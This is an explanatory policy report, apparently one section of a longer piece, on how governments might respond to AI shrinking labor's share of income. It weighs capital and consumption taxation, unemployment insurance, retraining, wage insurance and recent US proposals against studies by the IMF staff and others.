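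These results point in the direction Gopinath described, but they are too small to suggest that governments could no longer afford present programs. Governments could keep the deficit steady at existing tax rates by letting services grow 7.3 percent instead of 11.3 percent. The crisis she described would require a much larger fall in the labor share. Foreign ownership could make matters worse, since profits paid abroad may escape tax. In many developing countries, which tax capital more than labor, the same formula implies that a lower labor share would raise revenue.

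*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only after a dramatic and lasting fall in the labor share, which is unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. But in the main model of Bastani and colleagues, the labor share falls even though everyone stays employed and wages rise, because income from capital grows faster.

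*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the United States over the next 30 years but does not assign probabilities to them.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income |
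| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| Capital wins, with permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth |

The last scenario is closest to the one that worries Gopinath. Even the first would help the budget less than it seems to. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, and the faster growth would lower the final figure by 39 percentage points. About 30 of those points come from spending on pensions, defense and other programs growing more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would last, since past governments have kept much of their spending roughly steady relative to GDP. As in Europe, growth helps the budget mainly if voters accept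 a smaller public sector relative to the economy.

### The case for and against taxing capital income more

Brollo and colleagues give reasons besides lost revenue for taxing capital income more. One is that capital income is distributed more unequally than labor income. In Europe, the 10 percent of people with the highest labor income receive 20 to 30 percent of it, while the 10 percent with the highest capital income receive 60 to 95 percent of it. Another is that when profits are taxed less than wages, people who run their own businesses can avoid tax by paying themselves in profits, which shrinks the tax base even if their work hasn't changed.

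They suggest several ways to raise more:

- Governments could restore corporate taxes, which competition between countries has pushed down. In 2024 the authors expected the new global minimum tax to ease that pressure.
- An additional tax could apply to unusually high profits in any industry, not only AI.
- Governments could tax capital gains more fully. In the United States, gains on assets that a person still owns at death escape income tax.
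- Tax authorities could make more use of the bank information that countries now exchange.

The changes to capital gains and enforcement would address the "leakages" Gopinath mentioned. Without the change to capital gains, her preferred tax would miss much of the wealth that AI creates. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that without international cooperation, technology companies would avoid taxes through havens and transfers between subsidiaries. AI's mobility is therefore a problem for corporate taxes as well as for a special tax on AI.

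The main objection to taxing capital income more is that taxing the return on saving leaves less money for investment. Workers then have fewer and older machines, produce less, and eventually earn less. In influential earlier models, the best long-run tax rate on capital income was zero. Brollo and colleagues reply that later work has challenged those models' assumptions and that most economists now favor some tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto also find that the best rate is above zero, but small.

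Brollo and colleagues' own statistics do little to settle the dispute. Among advanced economies, each 1-percentage-point cut in the corporate tax rate was associated with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the labor share. The result was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when they included emerging economies. Some of the fall may come from business owners relabeling their wages as profits. The result also does not show whether workers gained or lost, because their pay can rise even as their share falls if the economy grows enough.

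Whether a tax on AI profits deters investment depends on where the profits come from. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return, which investors need to make an investment worthwhile, from "rents", the profit above that level. If an AI company earns large profits because it has no serious rivals, a tax on the excess will not deter investment, but if it earns just enough to pay for its data centers, a tax will mean fewer data centers. In principle, a government can tax rents alone by allowing full expensing and no deduction for interest. This complicates Gopinath's objection to tax breaks, because full expensing for every asset would not favor automation over other investment, while full expensing for software alone would.

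Korinek and Lockwood agree with Gopinath that wages cannot remain the main source of revenue if labor's role shrinks greatly. But they would mostly tax consumption instead, and use capital income taxes as a supplement. A constant 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. (For a consumption tax at rate c, the equivalent rate is c/(1 + c).) It taxes existing wealth as people spend it, without reducing the reward for new saving. But rich people who spend little can put off paying for a long time. Korinek and Lockwood would make capital taxes central only if AI systems ran businesses by themselves and reinvested nearly everything, leaving little human consumption to tax.

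According to Bastani and colleagues, Kleven and Zidar's *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (2026) finds that automation justifies more progressive taxes on wages. Such taxes would help if AI widened the gap between workers, but they could not make up for a large fall in the labor share.

Gopinath doubts that countries would reach a world of very low labor income without "huge amounts of social turmoil." If so, a government that waits for the labor share to collapse before changing its taxes may have to change them during a political crisis. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could prepare by investing in AI companies through public funds, whose returns would grow automatically if income shifted toward capital. Governments wouldn't need to forecast the labor share to do this, but taxpayers would bear the loss if AI stocks fell.

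## Can unemployment insurance and retraining protect displaced workers?

Changing the tax code might slow automation, but it wouldn't help workers who have already lost their jobs. In her 2024 IMF speech, Gopinath proposed helping such workers through training, better unemployment insurance (UI) and wage insurance. On training, she pointed to Singapore, which gives all adults unconditional grants for training throughout their working lives. The need was especially pressing in emerging-market and middle-income countries, where almost a quarter of young people are not in work, education or training.

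Gopinath said that training was necessary but would "not be sufficient", because AI could keep people out of work for a long time. She therefore wanted unemployment insurance to become broader, more generous and more portable. Portable benefits stay with workers when they change jobs, so someone who leaves a bank to work as a freelance bookkeeper keeps the protection she has built up.

### How benefits can raise later wages

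Suppose a claims clerk who earned $1,000 a week loses her job and has little saved. A warehouse offers her $650 a week. Another insurer would pay $900 for her experience, but she would need three months to find that job. Without benefits, she has to accept the warehouse's offer. If she receives $500 a week from unemployment insurance, she can keep looking until she finds the insurer's job, which makes better use of what she knows.

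Benefits can also lead people to search less hard for work, and a long spell without a job can damage a career. Unemployment insurance could therefore raise or lower wages after a layoff, depending on which effect is larger.

### Evidence from industrial robots

The IMF staff note relies on a study by its first author, Brollo (2024), in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*. She compared American commuting zones, which are local labor markets, between 2000 and 2007. She counted a zone as more exposed to robots if it had more jobs in the industries adopting them. Firms may buy robots because of other changes in their industry, so she used robot adoption in European countries to isolate the part of American adoption that reflected advances in the technology.

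Brollo called a state generous if its maximum weekly benefit, multiplied by the maximum number of weeks, was above the median in 2000. Leaving out the control variables, her equation is:

change in wages = β × robots + δ × generous + α × (robots × generous)

Here "generous" equals 1 in generous states and 0 elsewhere. β is the effect of robots in less generous states, and α is how much generous benefits change that effect.

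One additional robot per thousand workers, about the increase over the period, lowered the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points and hourly wages by about 0.8 percent relative to other areas. Wages fell about two-thirds less in generous states than in less generous ones, but employment fell by a similar amount in both.

Brollo also found that each additional robot per thousand workers raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 3 percent. UI did not remove this effect, perhaps because it ends after a few months. Most of the increase disappeared in states with generous social assistance, which she measured by the maximum cash welfare payment to a family of three with no income.

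She attributes the wage result to benefits giving people time to find jobs that suited them better, but she inferred this from average wages and did not observe individual job searches. Most states paid benefits for about 26 weeks and differed mainly in the size of the weekly payment, so the study is better evidence for higher benefits than for longer ones.

Average wages could also have held up because generous benefits led the least productive workers to stop looking for jobs. Brollo replies that employment would then have fallen more in states with generous benefits, and it did not. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions. She argues that any such factor would have to protect wages from robots without affecting employment, and her results held when she allowed for differences in average wage growth between states. That adjustment does not rule out a factor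 that changes how wages respond to robots, as strong unions might.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to AI. The wage benefit went mostly to workers without college degrees, while Gopinath expects AI to threaten many graduates. Brollo's study period also leaves out the kind of deep recession that worries Gopinath most. It ends in 2007 because the financial crisis changed American unemployment benefits so much.

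### Permanent or temporary increases?

Brollo and colleagues used the model economy from their analysis of automation taxes to compare two ways of making UI more generous. Both change the replacement ratio, which is the benefit as a share of the previous wage. One raises it permanently by 1 percentage point. The other raises it temporarily once unemployment is more than 1 point above its normal rate:

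increase in replacement ratio = 0.6 × (last quarter's unemployment rate − normal rate)

If unemployment rises from a normal 5 percent to 8 percent, a replacement ratio of 50 percent becomes 51.8 percent. Someone who used to earn $1,000 a week then gets $518 a week in benefits instead of $500.

Both policies help unemployed people maintain their spending, but the temporary increase improves overall welfare more. A permanent increase keeps discouraging job search after the transition, which raises unemployment, and the government must keep taxing wages to pay for it. A temporary increase helps most when jobs are scarce. Reduced job search does less harm then, because the jobs one person doesn't apply for mostly go to other applicants. The simulated increases are small, however, and a much larger one might discourage work more.

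American experience also supports temporary increases. In a policy framework on AI and jobs, the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites research finding that extended benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the COVID pandemic. This finding weakens Graetz and Michaels's suggestion that such extensions helped cause America's jobless recoveries.

The staff then added active labor market policies, such as retraining and help with job search, to the temporary benefits. Unemployment rose less than with benefits alone, wages fell less, and workers moved sooner into the sector that was hiring. But the staff assumed that these policies make such moves easier, so the simulation cannot show whether real programs do.

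In a version for developing economies, a larger response that began two and a half years after the shock worked better than a smaller one with retraining delayed until the fifth year. The value of such support also depends on who loses work. Older professionals with savings need less help to keep up their spending, and replacing part of a high salary costs the government more.

### Who misses out on unemployment insurance?

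Almost half of unemployed workers in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, according to Brollo and colleagues. Temporary workers and people entering or returning to the labor market often have not contributed long enough to qualify. Most countries also limit how long people can receive benefits, usually to less than a year. The limit in most American states is 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who needs to retrain before applying for a new kind of job.

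American benefits are also low relative to wages. States typically aim to replace about half of a worker's pay, up to a weekly maximum. If the maximum were $600, for example, an analyst who earned $2,500 a week would get 24 percent of her old pay. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank, says that benefits replace less than 40 percent of pay on average and that many states have shortened how long they pay them. If AI displaces well-paid office workers, raising the maximum would help them more than raising the share of pay that states aim to replace, because many would already be at the maximum.

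Some people who lose work never claim unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. States may also struggle to expand benefits quickly because many still use old computer systems. Anthropic notes that during the pandemic these systems took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

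The gaps are wider in poorer countries, where many people work informally, without a contract or payroll contributions. UI reaches very few of them, so governments mostly support unemployed people through social assistance, which does not depend on past contributions. Brollo and colleagues think UI could do more good in these countries than in rich ones, because people have smaller savings and find it harder to borrow. Digital systems could help governments reach informal workers, but wider coverage would cost more.

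### Why not pay everyone?

An unconditional payment to every adult would avoid most of these gaps. It would reach freelancers, informal workers and graduates who have never had a job, and nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible for a layoff.

Brollo and colleagues do not recommend a universal payment for now because of its cost. If a town of 100 adults, 10 of whom had lost their jobs, had $10,000 a month to spend, a universal payment would give each adult $100, while a targeted one would give each jobless person $1,000. They argue that AI has not yet caused widespread job losses and that existing programs in most advanced economies give more protection for less money. They instead propose a guaranteed minimum income for poor households, which governments would reduce gradually as a household's income rose and combine with training and help in finding work.

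Their view depends on jobs remaining available. They think that if human work became largely unnecessary, governments would need to share the gains through unconditional payments, and they advise considering in advance how to deliver them. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes preparing for both outcomes, with insurance for people who need time to change jobs and a small universal payment that could grow if the jobs did not return.

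### Does retraining raise earnings?

Some retraining programs work well. Brollo and colleagues cite research on American programs that prepared people for particular industries, such as health care, manufacturing or information technology. Participants' earnings rose by 14 to 38 percent in the year after they finished, and the gains lasted. But Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, so greatly expanding those programs might not achieve the same results.

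*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines retraining for workers whose tasks AI could do, using records of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023. It matches each trainee with a similar person who received only help with job search. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter relative to their matches, or roughly 15 percent of the average trainee's prior earnings.

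Those who trained for other AI-intensive occupations gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In a revised version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Most of it came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and a smaller part came from retraining for AI-related work. The less exposed occupations may become more exposed as the technology improves.

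These estimates provide little evidence on whether training helps people find work. Hyman and colleagues included only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three quarters after it, so they left out anyone who trained and remained unemployed. Caseworkers decided who received training, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The participants also had fairly low incomes, so the results may not apply to displaced lawyers or programmers.

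The most troubling result for Gopinath is that the gains came mainly from the years when employers had the most difficulty finding workers, which suggests that retraining may help least in a recession. In an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, however, labor market programs appeared to work better when jobs were scarce. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, governments have reason to offer retraining before a downturn as well as during one.

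Some employers already retrain their workers. *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025) reports a New York Fed survey in which 35 percent of service firms using AI in the New York area said they were doing so, up from 24 percent a year earlier. This fits Gopinath's account of firms keeping their staff in good times, but people who have already lost their jobs need training from someone else.

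### Wage insurance

A displaced worker may do better to take a lower-paid job quickly than to retrain. An American program made this easier for workers aged 50 or older who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $700 could receive up to $150 a week.

In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), Ben Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive study the program by comparing people who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50, who should otherwise have had similar prospects. Eligibility raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26 percent) more over those four years, not counting the subsidy. The program paid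 for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

This result is hard to reconcile with Brollo's explanation of why UI raises wages. The workers under 50 had extended unemployment benefits and mandatory training, so they had more time to search and learn, yet they did worse. Most of the older workers' gain came from returning to work sooner, and their new jobs were no worse. Perhaps a few months of benefits help people find a suitable job while a much longer absence from work hurts them, but neither study tested this.

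Wage insurance might not work as well on a larger scale. If employers knew that many applicants would receive a subsidy, they could offer lower wages and keep part of the benefit. Anthropic also notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Because wage insurance pays only people who find a job, it would do little for those who remain unemployed in a jobless recovery.

### Current American proposals

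The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, would adopt part of Gopinath's approach. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Like the IMF staff's temporary rule, this would provide more help in bad times. But AI could eliminate many jobs in one occupation without pushing overall unemployment that high, and the workers who lost those jobs would not get the full 52 weeks.

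In *AI Disruption Plan*, a proposal from the center-left think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) would add federal wage insurance for older workers who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. They do not estimate the cost of their benefits, but they would help pay for them by taxing investment income more like wages, which they expect to raise roughly $40 billion a year. If unemployment insurance paid a hypothetical $400 a week, $40 billion would fund another 26 weeks of benefits for about 3.8 million people.

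A program only for people displaced by AI would have to determine why each person lost their job. The worker-advocacy group NELP argues for reforming unemployment insurance instead of adding a separate AI program, pointing to the patchwork of temporary programs that Congress created during the pandemic.

A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that an open-ended federal entitlement would increase the national debt and make states less accountable for how they spend the money. The writer would merge 70 smaller safety-net programs, worth over $115 billion a year, into a fixed grant that states could use for retraining or relocation. This would limit federal spending, but the grant would not automatically increase in a recession, when Gopinath expects the most people to need it.
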